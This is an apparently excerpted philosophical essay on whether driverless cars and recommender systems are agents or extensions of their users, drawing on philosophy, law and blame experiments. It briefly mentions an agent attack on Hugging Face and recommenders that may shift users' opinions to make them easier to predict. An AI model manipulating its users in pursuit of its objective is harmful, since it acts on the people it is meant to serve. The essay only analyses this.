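If both the user and the maker contribute goals, one option is to count both as initiators. In *Computer systems* (2006), Johnson argued that the designer, the artifact and the user are all at work whenever someone acts with a computer. The designer makes the artifact to respond in certain ways, and the user sets it going for some purpose. The artifact then responds, perhaps long afterwards and with nobody watching.

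Johnson denied that computers are moral agents, for reasons that don't depend on the user. She listed five conditions that philosophers usually place on action: an agent with mental states that include an intention to act, a bodily movement, a causal link between the two, an effect on the world, and someone whom the effect can help or harm. She was willing to grant that computers meet the last four, but argued that they fail the first because they have no mental states and because an intention to act has to come from the agent's freedom. To explain the role of intention, she imagined two men, John and Jack, with identical beliefs and desires about Mary. John shoots her and Jack does not, because only John forms the intention to.

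Johnson's conditions make premise 3 unnecessary, as Rehak's definition of agency does. She uses the designer and user instead to show that machines, unlike sticks and stones, are not morally neutral. People built machines to behave as they do, so a machine's behaviour reflects its makers' purposes even when they are far away.

Johnson denied that a landmine acts autonomously when it kills a child years after a battle. Nobody set it off on purpose, and neither the soldier who laid it nor the engineer who designed it wanted to kill that child, but she argued that their intentions explain why it was there and why it exploded. She said the same of a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers and infects them with a worm. The program learns as it goes, so in time neither its designer nor its user knows exactly how it works. Johnson still held that it is part of an action but "not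 alone an actor", and that designer, artifact and user "acted as one".

The landmine example tests premise 3. The child's step is the input that triggers the explosion, but the mine's user is the soldier, because the mine is there for the soldier's purpose. So supplying input is not enough to make someone a user. Viewers differ from the child because they come to the app for something and often get it, but their clicks are also input, and clicking alone doesn't make them the initiators of a ranking.

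Johnson's phrase "acted as one" is harder to accept. The engineer who designed the mine may have died before the war in which the soldier laid it, and the two had no common plan. In the Volkswagen case, the company and many of its drivers wanted incompatible things, since those drivers thought they were buying a clean car and did not want one built to cheat. It is reasonable to say that designer, artifact and user all help to explain what happened, but calling them one actor requires some further link between them.

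### When the people involved are not working together

De Jong (2019), in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, raised a similar difficulty for Nyholm, who had allowed that a car might collaborate with both its owner and the company that updates it. De Jong replied that these are two separate collaborations. The owner and the car are trying to get to the grocery store, while the programmers and the car have goals of their own, and the owner and the programmers "are not quite on the same team".

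She illustrated this with Nyholm's questions for deciding who is most responsible, each of which might have a different answer. The person inside could stop the car, an engineer could update it, and someone else could be watching it from a control room. If the car crashed on the way to the shop because it was in the wrong place at the wrong time, it would be unclear whether the person who chose the destination or the people who made the navigation software were more responsible.

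De Jong was mainly worried that nobody might then be blamed. Parts of a car's software may come from several groups who have never worked together, and each may deserve only a little blame. If the company's senior managers took all of it, many people would think this unfair when no one could have foreseen the crash. If everyone involved took a share, their combined blame might not match the gravity of the harm.

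She agreed with Nyholm that the car doesn't act on its own. But her reply creates a problem for anyone who moves from there to premise 4, which assigns agency to the whole activity and not to the machine within it. If the car takes part in two activities with different goals, there are two wholes. When the car slows down behind a cyclist, delaying the owner to satisfy the company's safety rules, a defender of premise 4 has to decide which activity the slowing belongs to, and the owner's is not a good answer, since the slowing may annoy the owner.

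The difficulty is smaller for a taxi than for a car that someone owns. A taxi company agrees to provide a safe ride and the passenger agrees to pay for it, so cautious driving is part of what the passenger pays for, even if the passenger grumbles about it. The difficulty is greater for the recommender. Viewers agree to the app's terms of service, but few would say that they and the company are jointly trying to keep them watching.

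### How the law assigns what machines do

Lawmakers have had to decide who is acting when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, and they have increasingly looked to parties other than the user. The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* defines a "user-in-charge" as someone who is in a vehicle and in a position to control it, but isn't controlling it because a self-driving feature is engaged. With certain exceptions, this person commits no offence arising from the way the vehicle is driven. Under section 47, the way a vehicle is driven includes the use of signals and lights, for example, but not the driver's own condition or qualifications.

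SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*, a law firm's summary, explains that each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity" that is responsible for the way it drives. If a vehicle can travel with no user-in-charge, perhaps empty, a licensed operator must oversee it as well. So the Act has a legal category for the user but makes another party responsible for the driving. The scheme for authorising vehicles did not come into force when Parliament passed the Act in 2024, and in 2025 the government said it was aiming for full implementation in the second half of 2027.

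California has moved in the same direction. Its Vehicle Code defines the operator of an autonomous vehicle as the person in the driver's seat or, if nobody is sitting there, the person who "causes the autonomous technology to engage". This seems close to premise 3, but it leaves unclear whether the passenger or the company engages the technology in a driverless taxi. In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped an empty Waymo that had made an illegal U-turn and had to let it go because there was nobody to ticket. From July 2026, a state law, Assembly Bill 1777, lets the police issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the vehicle's manufacturer rather than the passenger.

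A US court has treated recommenders in a comparable way. Nylah Anderson, who was ten, died after trying a "blackout challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. TikTok had recommended a video of it to her. Her mother sued, and TikTok relied on section 230, a law that generally protects online services from liability for what other people post. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit held that the recommendation was TikTok's own expression, so section 230 did not protect it. The court drew on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a Supreme Court decision from the same summer that treated a platform's selection of other people's posts as the platform's expression.

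The judges added that they might have seen the case differently if the girl had found the video by searching for it. That matches the distinction between a ranking explained by the viewer's wishes and one explained by the company's goal.

*Anderson* allowed the mother's claims to continue without deciding whether TikTok was to blame for the death. The ruling binds only the federal courts in the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands. In February 2025, the Fourth Circuit reached a different result in *M.P. v. Meta*, holding that section 230 protected Facebook against claims about how its algorithm arranged other people's posts.

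These laws and rulings are evidence of how people in authority handle such cases. None of them fits the claim that what the machine does belongs to its user, but they don't prove the claim false. Legislators often assign liability to whoever can pay for the damage or prevent the next accident. An employer may have to pay when a delivery driver hits someone, even though the employer wasn't driving. Courts can also decide the legal consequences of a machine's behaviour without settling what the machine is. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, propose that the law should treat some conduct by AI systems as intentional for particular legal purposes, without treating the systems as persons or as conscious. A legislature could adopt that proposal without settling the philosophical question.

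### Whom people blame

Ordinary people's judgements are another kind of evidence about practice. Edmond Awad and colleagues tested them in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020). Participants read about imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. One driver controlled the car and another could step in, and either could be a human or a machine. In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course until the second driver wrongly took over. In others, the main driver was about to hit the pedestrian and the second driver failed to intervene, so both were at fault.

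When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less. The researchers worried that juries might therefore be too lenient about faults in automated cars, and suggested that national safety laws might be needed.

If people saw everything an automated car does as part of what its user does, one would expect them to blame the human even when only the machine had erred. Participants didn't, which counts against premise 3 as a description of how people think. But the humans in these stories were drivers who shared the controls. A taxi passenger has much less to do with how the car is driven, so the results are little direct evidence about taxis. The extra blame for the human when both were at fault doesn't show that participants saw the human as the initiator, because someone can be to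 blame without having started anything, like a lifeguard who fails to notice a drowning swimmer.

Blame also varies with factors unrelated to who started the trip. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (2021), Matija Franklin, Awad and David Lagnado compared how people blamed human drivers and automated vehicles for mistakes in easy and difficult situations. Participants took the difficulty into account for both, but they blamed the automated vehicles more. A direct test of premise 3 would have to vary whose goal the car was serving, and neither set of experiments did this.

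### Widening "user" to "some human"

A defender could claim only that the goal of some human or company, not necessarily the user, gives the machine's behaviour its purpose. The passenger's goal would then explain the trip to the shop, the taxi company's goal would explain the cautious driving, and the video company's goal would explain the quarrel at the top of the list. This version handles every case in which premise 3 fails because the maker's goal has replaced the user's.

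The claim that a human initiates whatever an AI system does would be empty if it meant only that some human appears somewhere in the system's history. People build every machine, so nothing a machine did could count against the claim. It would also be too broad, because it would apply to people as well. Every child has parents, and a taxi driver's employer may have set most of the rules the driver follows.

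The claim is testable if its defender must name a particular party whose goal explains the particular thing the machine did. Volkswagen's cheating software fits the claim, because the company's goal explains why emissions fell during the inspection. The attack on Hugging Face probably does not, because it did nothing to advance OpenAI's goal of measuring its agents' skills.

We also need a rule about where to stop when tracing an action back through the purposes behind it. A sensible rule is to stop at the party that chose the machine's objective and could change it, which in the example of the four videos is whoever sets *w*. The recommender put the quarrel first because the company wants viewing time, the company wants viewing time because advertisers pay for it, and the advertisers want to sell shoes. If we traced the ranking to the last of these purposes, it would be the shoe seller's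 action, which is absurd.

The initiator is often not a person. Nobody at the video company decided to show this viewer a celebrity quarrel, and the engineer who set *w* may have done so because a committee asked for more viewing time. If the goal belongs to anyone, it belongs to the company. A defender who widens premise 3 therefore has to accept that an organisation can have goals that none of its members has in mind.

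In the original argument, a machine acts only as part of what its user does, so the recommender is an extension of the viewer, as a pen is of a writer. The wider premise supports at most the conclusion that a machine acts only as part of what somebody does, and for a recommender that is usually the company. The viewer who watches the quarrel until two in the morning is then responding to something the company has done, rather than using the ranking to do something.

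## Whether user and machine together are a tool user, a team or a group agent

Premise 4 assigns agency to the whole activity and not to the machine within it, which leaves open who or what performs the activity. A passenger who takes a driverless car to the grocery store may be using the car as a tool. The two may be making the trip together, as two people carry a sofa together, or they may form a single agent with human and mechanical parts. The car may also belong to an organised group, such as a taxi company, that acts in its own right. Most of these possibilities are compatible with the car also being an agent.

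### Using an agent as a tool

Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, an essay for the Oxford Internet Institute, argues that AI is a tool. She contrasts this with talk of AI as a competitor that will displace people or as a collaborator. In her view, an agent acts with forethought and intention, regulates its own conduct and reflects on itself, and current machines can't do these things. The person is therefore the agent and uses AI to reach their own goals. She also cites critics who say that only agents of similar status can collaborate.

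A driverless car seems to have some forethought, since it predicts where a cyclist will be in a few seconds and plans accordingly. Margaryan could reply that this isn't forethought in the relevant sense, but she would need to argue for that. Part of her case is that AI should stay firmly under human control. One can agree without thinking that every AI system is a tool, just as one can want a bull kept behind a fence without thinking it is equipment.

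Köhler also treats AI systems as tools in *Instrumental Robots*, but he considers them agents too. He accepts Nyholm's view that a driverless car pursues goals under rules and supervision. He relies on functionalism, the theory that a state is a belief or a goal if it has the right causes and effects. For example, seeing a beer in the fridge usually causes the belief that there is one, and this belief, combined with a desire for beer, makes a person go to the fridge. Köhler thinks even a program that plays the board game Go has states with similar roles. He calls such systems minimal agents, meaning that they can act but can't be morally responsible.

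A minimal agent can also be an instrument. People use horses to travel and dogs to find drugs. When a horse walks to the next village with a rider on its back, the rider is using it to get there. Köhler thinks the passenger uses the car in the same way. He even says that the adult in Nyholm's bank robbery example uses the child as an instrument, although the child has its own goals and interests that matter morally.

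If Köhler is right, showing that a machine is a tool doesn't show that it isn't an agent. Someone who believes the car does nothing by itself has to explain why it is more like a pen than a horse. Pointing out that a passenger is using it doesn't help, because people use both pens and horses.

### Why the passenger and the car are not a team

Philosophers use the term "joint action" for what people do together and not just side by side. Hakli and Mäkelä use a definition on which two or more individuals perform a joint action if each intentionally does something in the true belief that they will thereby jointly achieve an end that each of them has. Two people carrying a sofa upstairs meet this definition because each intentionally lifts one end, wants the sofa upstairs, and correctly believes that together they will get it there.

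Suppose the car intentionally drives to the store. It doesn't share the passenger's goal of buying food, but both might be said to have the goal of reaching the store. The car most clearly lacks the belief that they are acting together. Its software needs an address and a model of the road, and it could make the same trip with only a parcel on the back seat. It doesn't need to represent the passenger as doing part of the trip, or the arrival as something the two will achieve together.

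Hakli and Mäkelä also hold that everyone who takes part in a joint action shares responsibility for its outcome, and that robots can't be responsible for anything. This is a weaker reason to exclude the car, because two four-year-olds can build a sandcastle together although neither is responsible in the way an adult is.

In *Instrumental Robots*, Köhler considers which theory of joint action would be kindest to Nyholm, who thinks that the car and its human supervisor collaborate. On Margaret Gilbert's theory, people who act together take on obligations to each other, which rules out anything that can't have obligations. John Searle's theory requires a special kind of "we-intention" that he considers a biological phenomenon. Michael Bratman's theory is less demanding. According to Bratman, Anna and Ben share an intention to drive home if they meet three conditions:

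1. Anna intends that they drive home, and so does Ben.
2. Each intends that they do so because of both these intentions, and through plans that fit together.
3. All of this is common knowledge between them.

Köhler points out that a car can do its job without meeting the first condition. The car may intend to drive to a certain address while the passenger intends to use the car to get home, and neither has to intend that *they* drive home. Nyholm has in mind a collaboration in which one party has authority over the other. But Köhler argues, using Scott Shapiro's extension of Bratman's theory, that even someone who follows orders as part of a joint action must share the intention to perform it.

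This shows that supervision alone doesn't make a team. It doesn't rule out teams of people and machines, and Köhler leaves that possibility open. An AI agent that writes software with a programmer may come closer to forming a team than the car does. It can keep a plan that includes both its own tasks and the programmer's, and revise its next steps when the programmer changes approach. It is harder to say whether it intends that the two of them finish the program or only keeps track of what the programmer is doing.

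A machine that met the conditions would be a counterexample to premise 4. A joint action needs at least two agents. When two people carry a sofa, for example, each of them acts. So if a user and a machine really worked as a team, the machine would be an agent too.

### Agency spread across people and things

Some writers think an agent extends beyond a person's body. In 2009, the anthropologist F. Allan Hanson argued that people and the things they act with form "extended agencies", and that moral responsibility lies with the whole that carries out an action. On this view, the agent that goes to the store is the passenger and the car together.

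The sociologist Bruno Latour developed a more radical version, which Fritz, Brandt and colleagues describe in *Moral agency without responsibility?* Latour used the word "actant" for both people and things so that he could describe them in the same terms. In one of his examples, people keep leaving a door open. Somebody can put up a sign, hire a porter or fit a mechanism that closes the door, but people then have to adapt to the mechanism's speed. Similarly, a hotel can attach a clumsy weight to its keys so that guests hand them in before going out. When asked whether people or guns kill, Latour answered that neither does, and that "responsibility for action must be shared among the various actants".

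Latour's theory implies that the car doesn't act alone, and neither does the passenger or anyone else. The argument about users is that the car is part of what the passenger does, and not the other way round. This requires a difference between car and passenger that Latour deliberately gave up. His sense of acting is also so weak that it covers door-closers, so the car easily counts as acting.

Fritz and colleagues want to restore the difference by using "agent" only for human beings. One of their cases is software Amazon developed to rate job applicants, which marked down CVs containing the word "women's". They don't suggest that anyone at Amazon meant to discriminate. They think we need separate terms for what people do and what computers cause in order to account for both human responsibility and the moral importance of such effects.

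Separate terms would help avoid confusion, but a definition that restricts agency to humans doesn't settle whether the car resembles a human agent in the ways that matter. It also excludes horses and dogs, and it does little to identify who is responsible when an AI system harms someone. Fritz and colleagues name eight candidates: the system, its users, the managers who chose it, their organisation, the data scientists, the people who supplied the training data, the software engineers and the developers of the underlying algorithms. The definition rules out only the system, leaving seven candidates.

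Kropp and Renner (2026), in *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility*, use the term "co-agency" for action that people and machines produce through their dependence on each other. Their example, a composite based on research into therapy for children, is a boy called Noah who washes his hands compulsively. He tries a wristband that measures his heart rate and skin conductance. When his stress rises, it gives him a gentle signal, and he can use the techniques he has learned to resist the urge to wash. The washing has become nearly automatic, and the machine's signal prompts him to think about what he is doing. So we can't assume that the human always contributes the deliberate part of an action and the machine the automatic part.

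Co-agency describes Noah's case better than it describes a taxi ride. A taxi passenger already knows what to buy before getting into the car. Noah's wristband is meant to help him regain control over his own behaviour, but it may also affect what he and his family try to do. If they learn from its signals which situations are stressful and begin to avoid them, his therapists will consider this a setback.

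Kropp and Renner argue that responsibility arises within such a network of people and devices, so we can't assign it to them separately. But they also point out that the actors who authorise the use of an AI system are never AI systems themselves, and that people can deliberately change technology. These observations make it easier to assign responsibility than their general claim suggests. If a clinic gave children an untested wristband, the clinic would be the obvious one to blame, however many others had contributed to the result.

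### Agency as something that people grant

Timaite and Castelle hold that agency is a status people give to something in their dealings with it, and that it depends on accountability. They don't locate it in the machine or in the pair of user and machine. They base this on work in linguistic anthropology that describes agency along two dimensions, flexibility and accountability. Flexibility means controlling one's behaviour, designing it for a purpose and anticipating how others will react. Accountability means that others can praise or blame the behaviour, and that one has a right or a duty to do certain things.

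The two dimensions, control and accountability, can belong to different parties. A person out walking controls where they go and is accountable for it. If the same person sits behind the wheel of a self-driving car that a company designed, the software controls much of the behaviour, and people disagree about who should answer for it. Timaite and Castelle conclude that it makes little sense to call a machine an agent until people or the law consistently hold it accountable. They ask whether a user would blame an AI agent that can't learn from the blame, or give it a gift and expect one in return.

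This supports part of premise 4, since it implies that one can't tell whether the car is an agent by examining only the car. However, it gives the user no special role, because people could hold the manufacturer accountable for the driving, or one day the car itself. It also seems to tie agency too closely to accountability. A wild crow that drops a walnut on a road to crack it isn't accountable to anyone, but it is still trying to get at the nut.

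Timaite and Castelle also warn of "agency washing", in which companies avoid liability by presenting their products as agents. That is a good reason to be suspicious when a company says its software made the decision. But a company can have a bad motive for calling its product an agent and still be right, and calling the car an agent doesn't excuse the people who built it.

### Companies as agents

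In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) argues that some organisations are agents over and above their members. His conditions for being an agent are much like Pettit's. He thinks that if we can't explain a group's behaviour without treating the group as an agent, we have a provisional reason to believe that it is one. Economists, for example, explain what companies do by treating them as pursuing goals. Pedestrians who happen to be on the same street don't form a group agent. Nor do villagers who cooperate on a shared project, because the agents are still the individual villagers.

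One reason to take group agents seriously is that an organisation can reach a decision that none of its members would have made. Suppose a taxi company has three directors and a rule that its driverless cars go out in snow if, and only if, the sensors can cope, the main roads are clear and enough staff are available to help remotely. The directors vote on each condition:

| | Sensors can cope | Roads are clear | Enough staff | Send the cars out |
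|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Director B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Company | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A two-to-one majority accepts each condition, so under its rule the company sends the cars out, although every director thinks it shouldn't. If the directors voted directly on the final question instead, the company would accept all three conditions and still keep the cars in, which would contradict its own rule. List cites mathematical results showing that a group that wants to be rational can't, in general, settle each question by looking only at what its members think about that question.

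List compares a company with an AI system, not with a user and a machine together. He suggests that group agents are a kind of artificial intelligence whose hardware is social rather than electronic. The passenger and the car are a poor example of a group agent because they have no procedure for forming a view as a group. If the passenger asks to stop for coffee, the car changes its route. The passenger's wish and the car's driving explain the whole trip, so there is no need to posit a third agent made up of both.

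The taxi company is a much better candidate for a group agent. It has goals, rules and ways of reaching decisions, and its cars fill some of the roles that drivers otherwise would. But the passenger is only a customer of the company. If the car acts as part of a larger whole in List's sense, it acts as part of the company rather than as part of what its user does.

### From the whole to the part

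Even if a larger whole acts, such as the company or the passenger and car together, that doesn't settle whether the car acts too, as with van Lier's "collaborative agent". When a courier company delivers a parcel, the courier also delivers it, but few people would call the van an agent.

The argument about users therefore needs a further premise, perhaps that a part of an acting whole is an agent only if it has a goal of its own. The courier has one, because he is trying to find the right door, but the van and a writer's pen don't. The premise can't be that only one thing acts in any piece of behaviour, because the courier and the company both act.

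This premise gives the right answer in these cases, but it makes the larger whole irrelevant. The car meets the condition if its goals of reaching the store and avoiding cyclists are its own, and fails if they are not, whether it is part of a larger whole or drives around by itself. The answer therefore depends on whether a system can own a goal that someone else gave it.

A stricter test, under which a part acts only if it has some goal that doesn't serve the whole, would exclude too much. A worker bee may do nearly everything for the good of the hive, but the bee itself is acting when it finds the entrance blocked and searches for another way in.

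List also notes that people make up a company, which can't act unless some of them do, whereas people usually only design an AI system and put it into operation. This difference makes the car look less like a part of anything the passenger does. Once the passenger has named the store, the car can drive there while the passenger sleeps. The passenger's request caused the driving, but that alone doesn't make the passenger part of it.

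### The responsibility gap

The question of what acts became urgent partly because of the worry about blame that Nyholm was answering. Robert Sparrow raised this worry about autonomous weapons in 2007. Suppose such a weapon does something that would be a war crime if a soldier had done it. The army could blame the commanding officer, but that would be unfair to an officer who had no control over what the weapon did. Blaming nobody would be unfair to the people it killed. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

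A harm of this kind, for which no one can fittingly be held responsible, is called a responsibility gap. List uses Johannes Himmelreich's definition, under which a gap arises when something that can act but can't be responsible performs an action, nobody else is fully responsible for it, and a normal human being who did the same thing would have been responsible.

By this definition, a machine that isn't an agent can't create a responsibility gap. But the argument about users doesn't solve Sparrow's problem, because denying that a machine is an agent doesn't show that a person is to blame. Suppose a driverless taxi injures a cyclist although its engineers tested it thoroughly, the company maintained it well and the passenger did nothing wrong. If the car is an agent, there may be a responsibility gap, and if it isn't, there has been an accident, but neither answer identifies anyone to blame.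 Blaming someone would require showing that they were careless, neglected a duty or took too great a risk.

Köhler argues in *Instrumental Robots* that there are fewer cases in which nobody is responsible than Sparrow feared. Nobody can predict the moves of a strong chess program, but this does no harm. If nobody can predict what an armed robot will do, sending it into battle is reckless, and whoever sends it is responsible for what happens. Köhler also compares a dog with a machine that behaves randomly, each with a five per cent chance of hurting a bystander. He thinks the dog's user is exactly as responsible as the machine's. So a user is no less responsible when the instrument is an agent.

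This is a good reply to Sparrow's point about the officer, who decides to use the weapon but doesn't control everything it does. It doesn't cover cases where the risk was small and everyone took proper care. Köhler calls these accidents and sees no responsibility gap in them. List is less willing to treat them like natural disasters, because an agent caused the harm. But when a careful owner's well-trained dog bites someone for the first time, people don't usually feel that a culprit is missing, which supports Köhler.

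List's example of the *Herald of Free Enterprise* supports the opposite view. The ferry sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found that the company was sloppy at every level, but the courts didn't hold anyone responsible to a degree that matched the disaster. Following Philip Pettit, List thinks the company itself should have been held responsible. The crucial difference from the dog is that a company can understand criticism of its safety procedures and change them.

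List thinks an AI system could also be responsible if it could make moral judgements, had the information it needed and controlled its choices, but he says existing systems don't meet these conditions. A driverless taxi could therefore leave a gap in responsibility where a ferry company would not.

### Who answers for a crash

Suppose the taxi hit the cyclist because its software mistook her for a reflection. The different accounts of the passenger and the car suggest different places to look for someone to blame:

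| Relation between person and car | What acts | Who answers for the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | The passenger, and perhaps the car | Any designer, seller or user who neglected a duty |
| Team | The car and its human partner | The partner who supervises the car |
| Extended agency | People and things together | Everyone involved, in unclear shares |
| Group agent | The company, and perhaps the car | The company, and some of the people in it |

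Köhler suggests that if the car is a tool, we should ask the same questions about it that people already ask about working animals. The seller of a police dog must have trained it well enough for the job and must warn the buyer of the risks, while the handler must keep it from hurting bystanders. He thinks makers and users of AI should meet stricter standards, because they have more control over its behaviour than people have over a dog's. A taxi passenger has little control over the car, so most of these duties fall on the company. The company is to blame if it knew that its software confused cyclists with reflections, but it may not be if it tested for such mistakes as well as anyone could expect.

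If the car is part of a team, Nyholm would look for the person who supervises it. An owner who is watching the road and can take over fits that role. A passenger in the back seat fits it less well, so in that case the company is again the more likely supervisor.

Extended agency helps the cyclist least. The road, the software, the passenger and the weather may all have contributed to the crash, but she can't ask all of them together for an apology or compensation. Someone still has to decide which of the people involved should have acted differently.

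On the group-agent view, she can blame the company even if no single employee did much wrong. List adds that individuals share the responsibility only if they played certain roles, such as knowingly operating the system, authorising its use or designing it. Requesting a ride probably doesn't count as operating the system, since the passenger couldn't know how the software would react to a reflection.

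List also makes proposals for cases where none of this identifies a culprit. Regulators could license an AI system for high-stakes use only if the system, or a legal representative, can answer for what it does. A recorder like the ones on aircraft could store what the car detected and how it reacted, so that investigators can find out what went wrong. Where a machine can't be responsible, its owner or operator could be strictly liable, which means they would have to pay for any harm even if they weren't at fault. The cyclist would then receive compensation whether or not the car is an agent, and the passenger wouldn't have to be treated as the driver.

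## Tests for where an agent begins and ends

Premise 4 claims that agency belongs to the whole activity. One way to check this would be to apply a test for agents to a driverless car alone, then to the car with its passenger. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several such tests. Most can detect a goal without mentioning a user, but they are less helpful for deciding where the thing that pursues the goal ends.

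### What an observer chooses to record

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, set out the three criteria that Figà-Talamanca later applied to the octopus's tentacle. They call a system interactive if it changes state in response to a stimulus, autonomous if it can change state without one, and adaptable if it can change the rules by which its state changes. None of the criteria requires a mind or free will.

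They add that whether something is an agent depends on the "level of abstraction" at which people describe it. *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction* (2004) defines a level of abstraction as a finite, non-empty set of observables. An observable is a variable with a fixed set of possible values, together with a statement of which feature of the system it represents. One observable may be enough to describe a traffic light in Rome: a colour that can be red, amber or green. In Oxford, that observable needs a fourth value, because red and amber also light up together.

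Leaving out details of a system can change how it seems to behave. Floridi and Sanders imagine someone who watches a chess game but can see only which column each piece is in. A rook that moves along its column seems to stay where it is, captures seem to happen by chance, and the game looks almost random.

A driverless car can look autonomous to an observer who records only its position and speed, because it seems to set off without a stimulus. If the observer also records the passenger's requests, they can see that the car is responding to one. In *Artificial agents and their moral nature*, Floridi makes a similar point about an ordinary car, which seems to speed up by itself if the observer ignores the accelerator.

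Whether a system counts as adaptable also depends on the level at which it is described. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), a reply to Floridi and Sanders, distinguishes the user's level from the designer's. A viewer may think a recommender is adapting because its suggestions change every week, while its designer knows they all come from a fixed table. The paper concludes that a system with an unmodifiable table is not a moral agent.

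Floridi thinks some levels are better than others. People can compare them by how informative their descriptions are, how much they explain and how well they fit the data. A description that includes the passenger's request explains more about the trip and makes the car look less autonomous. But the passenger is still outside the agent, because the request is an external input to the car.

### Systems that would act differently

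Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define agents in *Discovering Agents* as systems that would change their policy if their actions had different effects on the world. A policy is a rule for choosing what to do in each situation. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe is not an agent under this definition, because it would not change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit is an agent, because it would set different prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

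Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, which can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability *p* = 0.75 and otherwise slides the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70.

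If the mouse goes left, the chance is only 0.30, so it should go right. If the experimenters change *q* to 0.1 and give it enough trials to find out, it should start going left.

Kenton and colleagues represent this with two layers of variables. The first describes a single trial: the mouse's decision *D*, its position *X* and its reward *U*. The second contains a "mechanism" for each of these, which they write with a tilde. *X̃* is the chance of slipping, *Ũ* is the rule for where the cheese goes, and *D̃* is the mouse's own rule for choosing. They draw an arrow from *Ũ* to *D̃* if changing *Ũ* changes *D̃*.

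Kenton and colleagues then run two checks. If the mouse's choice no longer affects where it ends up, its rule should no longer depend on where the cheese is, which shows that the mouse was choosing for the sake of the result. If its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, its rule should no longer depend on the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a means. They prove that this procedure correctly identifies decisions, goals and agents under certain assumptions, including that every agent always does what is best for its goal.

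A thermostat fails the test. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still turn it on when the room is cold. But the thermostat and the process that created it pass when taken together, because designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues say that for most systems trained by reinforcement learning, the training process is an agent but the finished policy isn't, because it no longer changes. Butlin, by contrast, counts a finished system as an agent if it learned in the right way.

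### Two videos and a change of taste

Suppose an app shows each viewer one of two videos and its objective is clicks. A video of two celebrities quarrelling gets clicks from 30% of the viewers who see it, and a documentary about volcanoes gets clicks from 20%. Then tastes change and the two percentages swap.

A frozen recommender that had learned to show everyone the quarrel keeps showing it. Its clicks fall from 300 per 1,000 viewers to 200 and stay there, although the documentary would now get 300.

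A second recommender keeps learning. It records how often viewers clicked on each video in that video's last 1,000 showings. It shows the video with the higher rate to 90% of viewers and the other to the remaining 10%, so that it can notice changes. Before the swap it gets 270 + 20 = 290 clicks per 1,000 viewers. Over the next 1,000 viewers it gets about 180 + 30 = 210. Its records for the two videos are then, on average,

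quarrel: (100 × 0.30 + 900 × 0.20) / 1,000 = 0.21

documentary: (900 × 0.20 + 100 × 0.30) / 1,000 = 0.21.

Soon afterwards the documentary moves ahead, the recommender shows it to 90% of viewers, and clicks return to 290.

The third recommender is frozen, but its developers check it every month. They notice the drop, retrain it on recent data and install a version that shows the documentary.

| Recommender | Clicks per 1,000 viewers: before, just after, later | What passes the test | Is the viewer inside? |
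|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 300, 200, 200 | Only the recommender with the process that created it | No |
| Still learning | 290, 210, 290 | The recommender | No |
| Retrained | 300, 200, 300 | The recommender with its developers and their training process | No |

The frozen recommender passes the test only when its creation process is included, because its developers would have trained it differently if they had known the new probabilities before launch. The viewers are outside the boundary in all three cases because they are what changed. Their clicking determines what the recommender's choice leads to, as the ice and the cheese determine what the mouse's choice leads to. A viewer can pass the test separately, since she would stop clicking if every click opened an advertisement, but then she and the recommender are two agents with different goals.

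It can be hard to tell which of these cases a real recommender belongs to. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) warns that an observer can mistake an outside schedule for a choice. If the developers switched the two videos on the first of every month, someone watching the app might think it had adapted. The paper measures agency by how much a system's available actions can change what happens outside it. A recommender that can only show the quarrel scores zero. One that can show either video scores one bit if the outcome is which video appears, but only about 0.01 bits if the outcome is whether the viewer clicks, because the click rates, 30% and 20%, are so close.

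Some researchers worry that recommender systems push people towards extreme views because such people are easier to predict. One proposal was to have the system maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user, rather than actual clicks, so that it would gain nothing by changing the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that engineers usually build such a model from past clicks, so if people reacted differently to recommendations, the model would be different and so would the system's choices. The system may therefore still be influencing people in pursuit of its goal. If so, it is acting on its users, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it is part of what they do.

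### When the user ends up inside

The argument about users has a better case if the frozen app has a slider for "more documentaries". When a viewer who is tired of celebrities moves it, the app and the viewer together adapt, although the app alone would not have. But the viewer would pass the test without the app, and she would also pass together with her sofa. A whole can pass because one of its parts does, so passing doesn't show that the whole is the agent. The same objection applies to the retrained recommender, since its developers would pass without it.

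Kenton and colleagues describe one case in which their procedure merges a user with a machine. A person knows what they want, and a robot watches what the person does and tries to help. Both have the same goal, and the procedure assigns all their decisions to a single agent. It would probably also treat a passenger and a car as one agent if both were described as trying to get the passenger to the shop.

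Kenton and colleagues regard this result as a mistake, because there are really two agents, though a defender of premise 4 might welcome it. Their procedure separates agents by their goals, so it can't distinguish agents that have the same goal. It would also count two strangers pushing a van out of the snow as one agent if each wanted only to free the van. Kenton and colleagues hope that later work will correct this.

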